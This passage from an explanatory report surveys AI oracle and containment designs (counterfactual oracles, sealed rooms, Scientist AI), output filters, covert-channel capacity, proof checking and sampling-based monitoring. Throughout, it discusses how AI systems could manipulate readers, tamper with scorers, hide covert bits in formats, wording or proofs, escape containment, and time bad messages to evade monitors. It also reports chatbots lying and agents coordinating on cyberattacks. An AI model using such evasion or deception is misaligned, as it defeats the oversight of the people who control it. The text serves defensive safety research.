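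To find the best answer under this rule, let m be the average of F in the cases where nobody reads the answer, and v its variance in those cases. Since F − o = (F − m) + (m − o),

(F − o)² = (F − m)² + 2(F − m)(m − o) + (m − o)²

The first term on the right averages v. The second averages zero, because F is above m as much as below it. If p is the probability of an erasure, the expected reward is therefore

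−p × [v + (m − o)²]

The answer cannot change v or m, because nobody reads it in the cases that are scored. The oracle controls only the last term, which is smallest when o = m, so its best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads it, however small p is. If the transfer is equally likely to take 4 or 8 hours, answering 6 gives an expected squared error of 4, while answering 8 gives an error of 8.

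If the engineer read the answer before the computer scored it, v and m could both depend on o, and the oracle could score higher by making the outcome easier to predict. Erasures remove this incentive, even for long answers. One erasure can cover many questions, with the scores added together, so the oracle could fill a thousand-line table of forecasts and gain nothing by slanting any of them.

### Twenty-six companies

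Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the prediction was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if the network predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

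The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. By the paper's formula, a network that predicts every hidden profit perfectly has an average squared error of about 19 on public predictions, or a typical miss of more than 4 units.

An oracle trained on public predictions could have achieved a perfect record. For the same company it would predict 10.5, and the company would earn 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. Comparing its forecasts with the results would show no error, even though the forecast itself had raised the profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle gives up accuracy that comes from influencing the result.

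### Predictions that make themselves true

The prediction of 10.5 is self-fulfilling because it is correct only if the oracle publishes it. Researchers call predictions that affect their own outcomes performative. Some questions have several self-fulfilling answers. An oracle that aims only at accuracy can give any of them, and its choice affects what happens.

When an oracle's forecast can change the outcome, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that an accurate forecast scores best. Suppose a manager asks for the chance that a project will miss its deadline. If the forecast is 0%, she keeps everyone on the project and the chance is 30%. The higher the forecast, the more people she moves to other work, and at 100% the chance is 80%. If the chance rises linearly in between, only a forecast of 60% matches the chance that results from it. Counting a miss as 1 and a success as 0, that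 forecast has an expected squared error of 0.24. The oracle does best by forecasting 100%, which has an expected squared error of only 0.20 because it makes a miss more likely and the outcome therefore more predictable.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report with the highest expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once the report is made. In their simulations the gap was often more than 5 to 10%. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they found scoring rules that bring the best report as close as one likes to a correct one. They proved that no scoring rule can do this for questions with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*,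 also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a class of rules for yes-or-no questions that avoids this in a model with audits.

Even a correct self-fulfilling forecast may be unwelcome. If the project would have a 40% chance of missing its deadline without any forecast, a counterfactual oracle instead answers 40%. Suppose the manager reads this and reassigns a few people, which raises the chance of missing the deadline to 50%. The forecast is now 10 percentage points too low, but the oracle had no incentive to influence her in either direction.

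Like the low-bandwidth oracle, this design suits questions whose answers no forecast can affect, such as how much rain will fall next week. It also suits a reader who wants to know what would happen without the forecast, such as a manager deciding whether to step in.

### One question at a time

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs need an episodic reward. Without it, a counterfactual oracle could use an answer that somebody reads today to gain control of the computer that scores its hidden answers next month. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls an oracle myopic if it ignores how each prediction affects its other predictions. In Oberman's terms, such an oracle would be too impatient to build reliance on itself from one question to the next.

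An episodic reward still gives the system a reason to influence the reader during a question. For example, the chatbots that lied about bookings in Williams and colleagues' experiment won the simulated user's approval within one or two exchanges. Erasure deals with this by keeping the reader out of the scoring. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter instead kept the reader as the scorer and locked her in with the machine, in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

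### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) introduced a design in which an operator and a computer share a room that no information can leave while the door is shut. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. She can press a button to open the door at any time, but the episode ends before the door opens, and the system gets zero reward for every remaining step. If she doesn't press the button, the episode ends at a time limit.

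The system chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after she leaves the room, and by then its rewards are fixed. Gaining power outside therefore can't increase its reward, though winning her approval while she is in the room still can.

Cohen and his coauthors point out a gap in this argument. The rewards are stored in computer memory, which somebody could alter later. A system might work out that if it tricked the operator into starting the right process after she left, that process could change the stored numbers. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, nothing in the system's experience would contradict this idea.

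When the system chooses among possible models of the world, the paper's remedy is to give each model a lower starting probability the more memory it needs during an episode. A model that tracks only the room can leave the outside world frozen until the door opens, while one that also tracks outside events should need more memory. The penalty therefore favours models the paper calls benign, in which outside events caused by the current episode cannot affect that episode's rewards.

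The paper proves two results about the long run. First, the system eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some early episodes and less and less often afterwards. This requires that the true description of the world, and of the mentor's behaviour, be among the possibilities the system considers. Second, with a severe enough memory penalty, the system will almost certainly reach a point after which it uses only benign models. This also requires that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign take more memory than the true one.

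As evidence for the memory assumption, the paper compares ten simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a robot walk. The neural networks that succeeded at tasks with more variables were generally larger. Cohen and his coauthors call this evidence preliminary. It tests only whether bigger worlds need bigger models, while the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model of the same room.

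The proofs also don't cover the early episodes, before the system has learned that outside plans are useless. The 2019 version offers only an informal argument that the system will learn this quickly. Nobody could run the system as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. Cohen and colleagues call it "not remotely tractable" and hope that practical systems can borrow its features.

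Inside the room, the system is rewarded for convincing the operator, whether or not it is right. Cohen and his coauthors accept this but consider it a recoverable failure. If a solution turns out to be wrong, the operator can use another episode to ask for the best argument against the next solution. They also suggest putting two systems in the room to argue opposite sides, or rewarding a system for making the operator's own forecasts more accurate.

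They also consider blackmail, in which the system could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. They reply that it can act outside only through her, so she can defeat the threat by doing nothing when she leaves. That works for a threat she recognises. But if she leaves with code that she believes is a good repair, she will probably install it, and a mistake in it could do damage even though the damage would earn the system nothing. She also can't test the repair on another machine or ask a colleague before she scores it.

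### A predictor without goals

These designs assume a system that pursues reward, and they ensure that influencing the reader earns it none. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a system that pursues no goals in the world. One part of this "Scientist AI" generates theories to explain its data, and another uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the paper, also designed the sealed room.

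Training adjusts the system's parameters towards a goal that is fixed in advance and depends only on a stored set of data, so what people do with a prediction never affects its score. LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, calls this property consequence-invariance in *The Case for Scientist AI*. The data also separate the statement "someone wrote X" from "X is true". A system trained to continue human text may learn to write as a persuasive person would, whereas the Scientist AI should learn that people write persuasive things without having to do so itself.

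Bengio and colleagues want every question to have a single correct probability, because a system that could choose among equally good answers could use that choice to influence the reader. A question whose premise has zero probability doesn't have a single correct answer, because a conditional probability is a ratio, and in this case the ratio is 0/0, which any answer fits. Their system would refuse such questions. It would also keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer.

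To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, users could ask what would happen if the answer had no effect, for example because someone deleted it at once. A second copy of the system could then judge whether showing people the answer would do harm. But if nobody ever deletes answers, the system has to reason about a situation missing from its data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that people commit to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. The question can then assume that this number came up, which is unlikely but possible.

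A goal might still arise inside the system. Bengio and his coauthors argue that a theory containing a hidden agenda needs a longer description, and each extra bit halves its starting probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. However, ten bits of better fit to the data would cancel that penalty, and a large training set holds far more than ten bits. The argument therefore depends on their second point, that computing a hidden plan uses up capacity and makes predictions worse. They say this threat needs more research.

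*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team under Yoshua Bengio, gives a more formal version. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such patterns are rare among untrained networks and that training does not reward them. From these assumptions, it proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes more than a chosen level of harm when used with safeguards. The proof depends on the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, which the paper argues for but does not measure in large trained models.

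### Tampering with the scorer

Erasure moves the risk of manipulation from the reader to the computer that scores the answer. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argued that this computer can be simple enough to be safe, since it only has to compare the stored answer with the outcome. The researcher Alex Turner objected in the discussion that the scorer is a physical machine that the oracle's output might affect. Protecting the scorer from attack is then the same task as making a box hard to escape from. People also can't check the hidden answers for an attack, because the design depends on nobody reading them.

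Wei Dai replied that the risk still seems much smaller than when people or complex software handle the answer before scoring. This seems right, because a program that subtracts one number from another offers far less to exploit than an engineer does. A laboratory could also check the recorded outcome against other measurements without reading the answer. But if the scorer takes its outcomes from a website, anyone who can edit the website can change the reward.

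### Questions that a computer cannot score

Automatic scoring rules out many of the questions that operators most want to ask, such as Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of whether a medical treatment will work. The answer to that question is meaningful only if, whenever an erasure hides the answer, someone actually tests the treatment and the computer receives the result.

The problem is worse for questions about granting dangerous permissions. To score the question "Is this model safe to connect to the network?", a laboratory would have to connect the model whenever an erasure hid the answer, and then measure any damage. It could use an isolated test network instead, but the oracle would then be predicting the model's behaviour on the test network.

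Proponents have looked for useful questions whose answers can be scored. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best suggestions asked the oracle what people would have achieved if they had done a piece of work themselves. For example, a laboratory could ask what report five engineers would write after studying a fault for a month. After an erasure, the engineers would do the study and a computer would compare the two reports. If one answer in a hundred were erased, the laboratory would pay for one study per hundred questions. The oracle's best answer would be about as honest as the engineers. But the computer would need a reliable way to compare two long reports, which is much harder than subtracting one number from another.

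Rare erasures also slow learning. A laboratory that asked 50 questions a day would get one score every two days. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* adds that giving all the other answers zero reward might mislead the training. Respondents suggested skipping those answers in training and teaching the oracle beforehand on questions with known outcomes, so that erasures would only have to keep it up to date.

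A poorly trained oracle might also produce a harmful message by accident. One respondent said the chance of producing one at random is tiny. That is true of random characters, but a language model learns from human writing how to persuade people before it receives its first score.

### Asking a second oracle

An engineer whose oracle's answer is erased will naturally want to ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle can anticipate it. The first oracle's best answer is then the expected outcome given that people read the second oracle's answer, rather than the expected outcome when they read no forecast.

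For the fictional company that would earn 6 if no one read a prediction, a lone oracle predicts 6. If people ask a second oracle after an erasure, the second predicts 6, the company earns 7.8, and the first oracle's best prediction becomes 7.8. If a third oracle backs up the second, the first predicts about 8.9. With a long enough chain of backups, the first oracle's prediction approaches 10.5, the self-fulfilling value that the design was meant to avoid.

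A laboratory can forbid its own staff to ask again, but it cannot control other organisations whose oracles forecast the same market. A commenter on Wei Dai's post noted that each oracle would then learn from outcomes the others had influenced, unless they all shared the same random draw.

Oracles might also cooperate without exchanging messages. If they expect similar systems to choose as they do, they could combine their answers, like the folder and file oracles described earlier. Armstrong conceded in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* that this would defeat both of his designs. One response in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* is that the design seems to need an oracle that considers only what its own answer causes. Nobody has shown that scoring answers one at a time reliably produces such an oracle.

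### When a trained model pursues something else

Training a model with a reward does not guarantee what the trained model will pursue. Wei Dai compared a model that minimises the true distance between its answer and the outcome with one that minimises the number in the scorer's memory. The two behave identically until there is a chance to tamper with that number, so developers cannot tell them apart by their training scores. Even the first could be dangerous if it tried to change the outcome to fit its answer.

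The same doubt applies to episodic reward, because a training method can score one question at a time and still favour long-term influence. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, one participant described a method that leaves a model unchanged whenever it succeeds at a question and scrambles it completely whenever it fails. The models that survive longest are those that keep succeeding, including any that use one answer to make later questions easier.

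Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that most common training methods adjust a model to perform better on the current question, and that he saw no obvious way for them to favour performance on later ones. Wei Dai added that each adjustment should push a model away from giving up accuracy now for a gain later. Another participant was less confident, because a model that aims for good results in general may be simpler, and so easier for training to find, than one that aims only for good results on the current question.

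For systems trained to achieve results, this worry is no longer only theoretical. In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had recently worked together towards goals nobody had specified, including cyberattacks. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's goals match the ones they wrote down. Because those agents were trained to get things done, their behaviour is weak evidence about how a pure predictor would turn out.

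Interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that critics doubt that the Scientist AI would be as sound in practice as on paper, and think it may come too late to matter because leading models improve quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio answers that the design need not cost more, that developers could build it in stages, and that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. In *AI Safety* (2026), for example, an agent proposes a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and fixed thresholds determine whether the patch goes ahead, needs human approval or is blocked.

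The guarantee in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. An agent built around the predictor would again have something to gain by influencing the people who read its proposals, and the predictor would have to identify a manipulative proposal as harmful before those people saw it.

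## Filtering outputs: fixed formats, rewriting and machine-checked answers

A manipulative proposal can look just like a good one, so manipulation is hard for a program to recognise. A filter, which blocks or alters an output before anyone reads it, can check something simpler, such as whether the output has the right format or comes with a valid proof. It can also rewrite the output to remove choices that the reader doesn't need.

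### Fixed formats

Suppose a model reports faults on a form with three fields: one of 1,024 files, a line number from 1 to 1,000 and a severity from 1 to 5. The model can write anything, but a short program passes on only these three values. The form can be filled in 1,024 × 1,000 × 5 = 5,120,000 ways, so its residual capacity is 22.3 bits.

Adding a 200-character comment field would let the model send about 240 more bits if the comment must be sensible English, and up to 950 if nobody checks it. The field has more than ten times the capacity of the rest of the form, and enough space for the model to make an argument.

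Governments use a similar approach when they keep secret and less secret data on separate networks. They connect the networks through guards, which pass only approved kinds of data and check the contents against rules. A guard can also remove detail that the recipient doesn't need. For example, a position report might give latitude and longitude to five decimal places, which is accurate to about a metre. If the recipient needs the position only to the nearest kilometre, the guard can round off three digits from each coordinate. Those six digits could have carried 19.9 bits of covert content per report.

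The timing of messages and their network headers (the addressing information attached to the data) can also carry hidden signals, so they need similar treatment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way for an auditor to check that a data centre isn't secretly sending out the results of undisclosed work. Taps on every wire record a fingerprint of the data that passes, and the auditor can later demand the full data and check it against the fingerprint. A gateway erases timing, header and other signals that this check would miss. The audit may deter covert messages, but it happens too late to protect an operator who has already read a persuasive one.

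### Proving what an agent can do

An AI agent usually acts through a surrounding program, called an agentic framework, which reads files or calls tools at the model's request. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) shows how to prove that a framework obeys a written policy whatever the model requests. The proof treats the model as a procedure that can return any request in the permitted format at any time, so the result doesn't depend on the model's training, abilities or goals.

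The method compares a simple description of the framework with a detailed one. A proof checker first confirms that every action in the simple description obeys the policy under every possible sequence of requests. It then confirms that the two descriptions start in matching states, that every step of the detailed one matches a step the simple one takes in response to the same request, and that the detailed step obeys the policy whenever the matching simple step does. Together, these checks show, step by step, that the detailed description never breaks the policy.

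Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework with four kinds of request. Their policy lets an agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only approved tools and take a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the formal descriptions and proofs. Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about programs, verified each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

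The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to affect the outside world, such as through a flaw in the operating system. It also does not cover timing. The policy itself has to express what people want. In one run, a language model left part of a formal description empty because the template did not fit the program. The matching safety rule passed every automatic check, but it was true only because it applied to an empty list.

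A policy of this kind can refer to a request's type and arguments and to the system's state, but not to what a text means. Moon and Varshney therefore place truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation outside the method's scope. If a model asks an engineer to connect its server to the network, a verified framework could guarantee that the server stays disconnected until she approves, but it couldn't guarantee that the request is honest or stop the model from persuading her to approve.

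Permitted requests can also carry covert content. If an agent may read any of 1,024 files, each read can signal 10 bits to anyone who sees the access log, without breaking the policy. The narrower the designer makes the interface, the less covert information can get through and the stronger the guarantee, so a framework that lets the agent run any command guarantees very little.

### Rewriting the text

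Many outputs have to be prose. A rewriting filter replaces the model's text with a version that has the same meaning but standardised wording. If the filter turns 16 replies with the same meaning into one, the choice among them carries no information, where it could have carried 4 bits.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter for the text an agent sends out. The filter first deletes invisible characters, replaces Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, and puts labelled data fields in a fixed order. Later stages standardise spacing and punctuation, replace each group of synonyms with a single word, and choose one form for contractions and for active or passive sentences. Another stage can use a language model to rephrase the whole text.

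To test the filter, Metere hid random bits in messages, passed the messages through it and tried to recover the bits. The default settings, which make only changes that leave legitimate text intact, destroyed everything hidden in invisible characters, lookalike letters and field order, but let through everything hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms or encoded blocks of data. With every stage active, none of the bits got through.

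A separate test of the wording stage ran 40 trials for each of four methods of hiding bits in synonyms, contractions and grammatical voice. Metere's decoders recovered 51.6% of the bits correctly, no better than guessing. Rounding send times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, but sending messages at fixed intervals closed it.

These results don't show that the residual capacity is zero, because Metere measured only what his own decoders could recover. Another code could use choices that a faithful paraphrase has to preserve, such as which repairs a model lists and in what order. Metere acknowledges that at least one bit always remains, because the agent can choose whether to send a message.

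His filter for images has the same difficulty. It removes data hidden in very small differences of colour, but it can't remove differences in overall brightness without ruining the images, so it rounds each image's brightness to one of eight levels. A sender can still hide up to 3 bits in each image this way. A sender could also hide data in slightly larger differences of colour, which the default settings don't remove because doing so might visibly damage the image.

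Rewriting a model's output should do little to make it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found in experiments that models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, which a faithful paraphrase would keep. A rewriter could remove flattery, which Jones and colleagues found was associated with changing people's minds. But to remove a misleading argument or restore a repair that the model left out, it would have to judge the content and perhaps know things that aren't in the text.

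A language model used for rewriting also reads untrusted text, which may contain instructions meant to take it over. To prevent this, Metere gives the model a fixed instruction and marks the text as data. If the model is unavailable, the rewriting stage passes the text on unchanged. This keeps a commercial service running, but a laboratory that distrusts the original model should block the text instead.

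### A verdict or a proof

For some questions, a program can check whether an answer is correct. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) proposed building more reliable oracles for mathematics by combining theorem provers, which verify each step but are laborious to use, with computer algebra systems, which solve equations quickly but have known flaws. They worried that a larger AI system could exploit such flaws to manipulate people with answers that are hard to verify.

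The most restrictive design, described earlier, lets people choose a theorem and learn only whether it has a proof. In Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue about this design, the AI sends its proof to a checker, which outputs 0 or 1 before an incendiary charge destroys it. The sceptic in the dialogue objects that researchers rarely know in advance exactly which theorem they need. If the AI could propose theorems too, it would again have many ways to influence people.

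A verdict carries at most one bit. If the statement has no proof, a sound checker outputs 0 whatever the model submits. If a proof exists, the model can submit it or hold it back, so there are two possible outcomes. The model can therefore conceal a truth but cannot get a falsehood approved. As *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* puts it, the question predetermines the output, or there is no output. The one-bit limit assumes that people release the verdict at a fixed time.

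People can still obtain a long answer from short verdicts. A comment on Arbital's entry suggests asking whether a problem has a solution that starts with 1, or one that starts with 0. Suppose engineers know that a problem has a 128-bit solution. They ask the model to prove either that some solution starts with 0 or that none does, then do the same for each later digit. Only one of each pair of statements is true, so the model can't choose the digits. If the engineers stop at the first question the model fails to settle, it can choose only where they stop. That gives 129 possible outcomes, or about 7 bits.

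Passing on the proof gives the model much more freedom, because a theorem can have many valid proofs. One task in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) is to certify that a circuit cannot reach a forbidden output within a given number of steps. The model can submit a proof of up to 16,777,216 bytes, which the checker accepts or rejects.

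| What people receive | Choices left to the model | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a statement with no proof | 1 | 0 |
| Verdict on a provable statement | 2 | 1 |
| 128 proved digits, stopping at the first failure | 129 | 7 |
| A proof with 20 steps that work in any order | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 61 |
| A file of 16,777,216 bytes | 2 to the power 134,217,728 | 134 million |

The last row is an upper limit, since most files of that size are not valid proofs. The fourth row counts only the order of the steps, not their wording.

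The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer than these examples. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found it with Claude, announced it on 20 November 2026 in a four-page note. Alpöge released the proof itself only as Lean code, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the code is about 17 million lines long and that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

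Nobody could have read it all by then, because reading one line per second would take 197 days. Lean can check the steps, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement being proved expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

A verdict on this theorem carries at most one bit. But if one line in a hundred offered a choice between two equally good names, the code could carry 170,000 bits, about as much as 23,000 words of English, and Lean would accept every version. A successful check therefore cannot rule out covert content, though this is no reason to suspect any in this proof.

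A laboratory could reduce the capacity by deleting comments, renaming everything by a fixed rule and removing unused steps. Rewriting is safer for proofs than for prose, because Lean can confirm that the new version still proves the same theorem. However, the main ideas would survive, including the model's choice of approach.

### Answers that come with a proof

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies proof-checking to decisions outside mathematics. An authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can always evaluate. Given an input x, the AI system returns an answer y with a proof that φ(x, y) = 1, meaning the answer complies with the rule. An independent program checks the proof before anyone acts on the answer. The user also commits the question, answer and proof to a permanent log, and reveals the proof only during an audit.

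Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculations, autonomous vehicles and recommendations. How much information an answer can still carry depends on how many answers satisfy the rule. If only one amount of tax is correct, the system can either give that amount or fail to answer, so its output carries at most one bit. If 1,024 films satisfy the rule for a recommendation, the choice carries up to 10 bits, and the system can pick whichever film suits its purposes.

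This removes one difficulty with Lampson's masking remedy, which required the customer to compute the bill. Here the customer only has to check it, which may be much easier, but the rule must still allow only one valid amount.

The method does not cover free-form prose, and it cannot establish that the inputs are genuine or that the rule is right. *Conditioning Predictive Models* objects more broadly that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they might want from a powerful AI system. It adds that a checker is likely to have weaknesses, especially if people ever see the outputs. An engineer who asks whether a new model is safe to connect to the network has no rule φ to give the checker, because nobody has defined "safe" precisely enough.

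### What the undecidability of harm rules out

Some researchers argue that a reliable filter is impossible in principle. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input would harm people.

The proof starts with any program T and input I. It constructs a new program that runs T on I and, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so Harm could be used to determine whether T finishes on I. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input.

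The result is correct, but it requires Harm to classify every possible program without ever missing a harmful one or flagging a harmless one. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable only if some strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. But a laboratory could accept a filter that also blocks many harmless actions.

Such a filter could require each output to come with a proof that it obeys a safety rule. The filter would check the proof for up to three minutes, pass the output if it finds the proof valid, and otherwise reject it. It would always finish, and if its checker is sound, it would never pass an output that breaks the rule.

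This filter would reject the program built from T and I unless someone supplied a valid proof that T never finishes. Sometimes T would run forever but no one would have supplied a proof, so the filter would reject a harmless program. That mistake reduces usefulness but causes no harm. The checker in the circuit task already works this way. It has 180 seconds, so it rejects even a valid proof that takes longer to check.

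*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, also points out that engineers need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program as part of its own operation. CSER answers that people could design the machine not to do so, though its behaviour might still be hard to predict in practice.

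*On Controllability of AI* (2020) regards powerful AI systems as impossible to contain, but notes that the proof applies only to arbitrary programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) likewise defines a universal verifier as one that must decide for any program it receives. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that developers can still build systems with proven properties, and recommends designs that always finish running.

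Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. In an earlier version, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) observed that people use phones every day without a proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, but doubted that people could be equally confident about a superintelligent machine. This practical doubt seems stronger than the theorem, because we can learn little from experience with ordinary apps about a system that may be looking for an output its filter will miss.

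For an output channel, defining the safety rule is a more serious problem than undecidability. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues assumes an instruction that harms people, so it never has to define harm. People can consider every answer in advance if an oracle can give only 32. But if it writes an essay to an operator, proving the essay harmless would require a formal description of how the operator will react, which nobody has. A filter that required such a proof would therefore reject every essay.

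### Decontaminating a message from space

Hippke and Learned (2018) make a different impossibility claim in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, arguing that nobody could make a complex message from an alien civilisation safe with certainty. People could print a simple black-and-white image and study it on paper, so any harm would come from its meaning. Longer messages would need a computer, and opening a compressed one would mean running instructions supplied by the aliens.

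Even text for a typesetting program can contain code. Hippke and Learned give the example of a formula from the start of a supposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written for TeX, which mathematicians use to print equations. TeX is a complete programming language, so a TeX document could contain a virus. Files for the proof checker Lean can also contain programs that run during checking. A laboratory should therefore check a model's proofs on an isolated machine, using a separate checker that doesn't run the model's programs.

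Hippke and Learned then imagine that the message contains an AI system, which people run in a sealed computer on the Moon with bombs ready to destroy it. The system might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, or bargain with a guard whose daughter is dying. They argue that it will eventually get out because its chance of escape is above zero in every period.

That conclusion does not follow if the experiment ends or the annual chance of escape falls quickly enough. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one escape would be less than 10% if people destroyed the computer after ten years. If the annual chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total chance would never exceed 2%.

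Hippke and Learned argue convincingly that people cannot be certain of making a complex message safe while still running its code. They don't show that filtering fails to reduce the risk, and they accept that people could destroy the message. They encourage people to read an incoming message, because they consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large.

A fixed format would avoid much of the technical danger they describe, because a filter could reject code and compressed files and pass on only plain text or simple images. The text could still threaten people, mislead them or make them an attractive offer, and someone or something would have to inspect its meaning to judge that.

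## Inspecting outputs when reviewers can read only a fraction

A monitor is a person or model that examines outputs and raises an alarm. Someone has to read a message to judge what it means, and models write far more than people can read. Adults read English silently at about 240 words a minute, so a human monitor working without breaks would read about 115,000 words in an eight-hour day. A model that writes 50 words a second produces 4.3 million words in 24 hours, so reading all of its output would take 37 or 38 such monitors.

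Laboratories also run many copies of a model at once. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If each agent wrote 50 words a second, reading all their output would take 375,000 full-time readers. OpenAI cites such large setups as a reason for its stricter controls during research, along with the huge number of actions that models in training take without a person looking at each one.

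### The chance of catching a bad message

Suppose reviewers read a random share f of all messages, and recognise a bad message with probability d when they read it. They catch any particular bad message with probability fd. If a model sends m bad messages and each has the same independent chance of discovery, the reviewers miss all of them with probability (1 − fd)ᵐ. Their chance of catching at least one is therefore

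1 − (1 − fd)ᵐ

If reviewers read 1% of messages and recognise 80% of the bad ones they read, they have a 0.8% chance of catching a single bad message and about a 55% chance of catching at least one of 100. On average, 124 bad messages get through before reviewers catch one.

| Bad messages sent | Reviewers read 1% | Reviewers read 10% | Reviewers read 1% and share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
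| 1 | 0.8% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 57% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 55% | 99.98% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | over 99.99% | 80% |

The last column assumes that a model uses the same trick every time, so the chances of catching it in different messages are no longer independent. It also assumes a 20% chance that no reviewer can recognise the trick. Reading more messages then never raises the chance of a catch above 80%, because reviewers who can't recognise the trick in one message will miss it in the others too.

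Random checks work well against harm that takes many messages, such as leaking a large customer file ten bits at a time. They offer almost no protection against a model that lies only once in a year, about its own access.

Reviewers can catch more harmful messages of a particular kind by reading all messages of that kind instead of sampling only at random. Suppose a model sends 100,000 messages a day, of which 200 concern permissions. Staff can read 1,000 messages and recognize 80% of the bad ones they read. If one of the permissions messages is bad, reading all 200 raises the chance of catching it from 0.8% to 80%. Staff can still check 800 of the remaining messages at random, which they need to do because a model could disguise a harmful request, such as by describing a change that widens its access as a routine repair. The selection should also be unpredictable, or a model could save its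 bad messages for when nobody is reading.

### Nine real alarms in a thousand

A second model can read everything the first one writes, but people then have to check its alarms. Suppose a monitor reads a million messages, ten of them bad, and catches 90% of the bad ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the good ones. It raises 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

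At five minutes per alarm, one person would need 84 hours, or more than two working weeks, to check them all. There is a 39% chance that the first 100 alarms would all be false, and by then the person may well be checking less carefully.

A second automated check can reduce the number of alarms a person has to review. Suppose it passes on 90% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 8 real and 10 false alarms remain, which a person can check in an hour and a half, but the share of bad messages caught falls from 90% to 81%. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag the same harmless messages, the second will remove fewer false alarms.

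### Staged monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Its first stage uses activation classifiers, small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it generates. These pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators check the model's tool use, any visible reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

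According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), by late October the system had four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond after these layers have run. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

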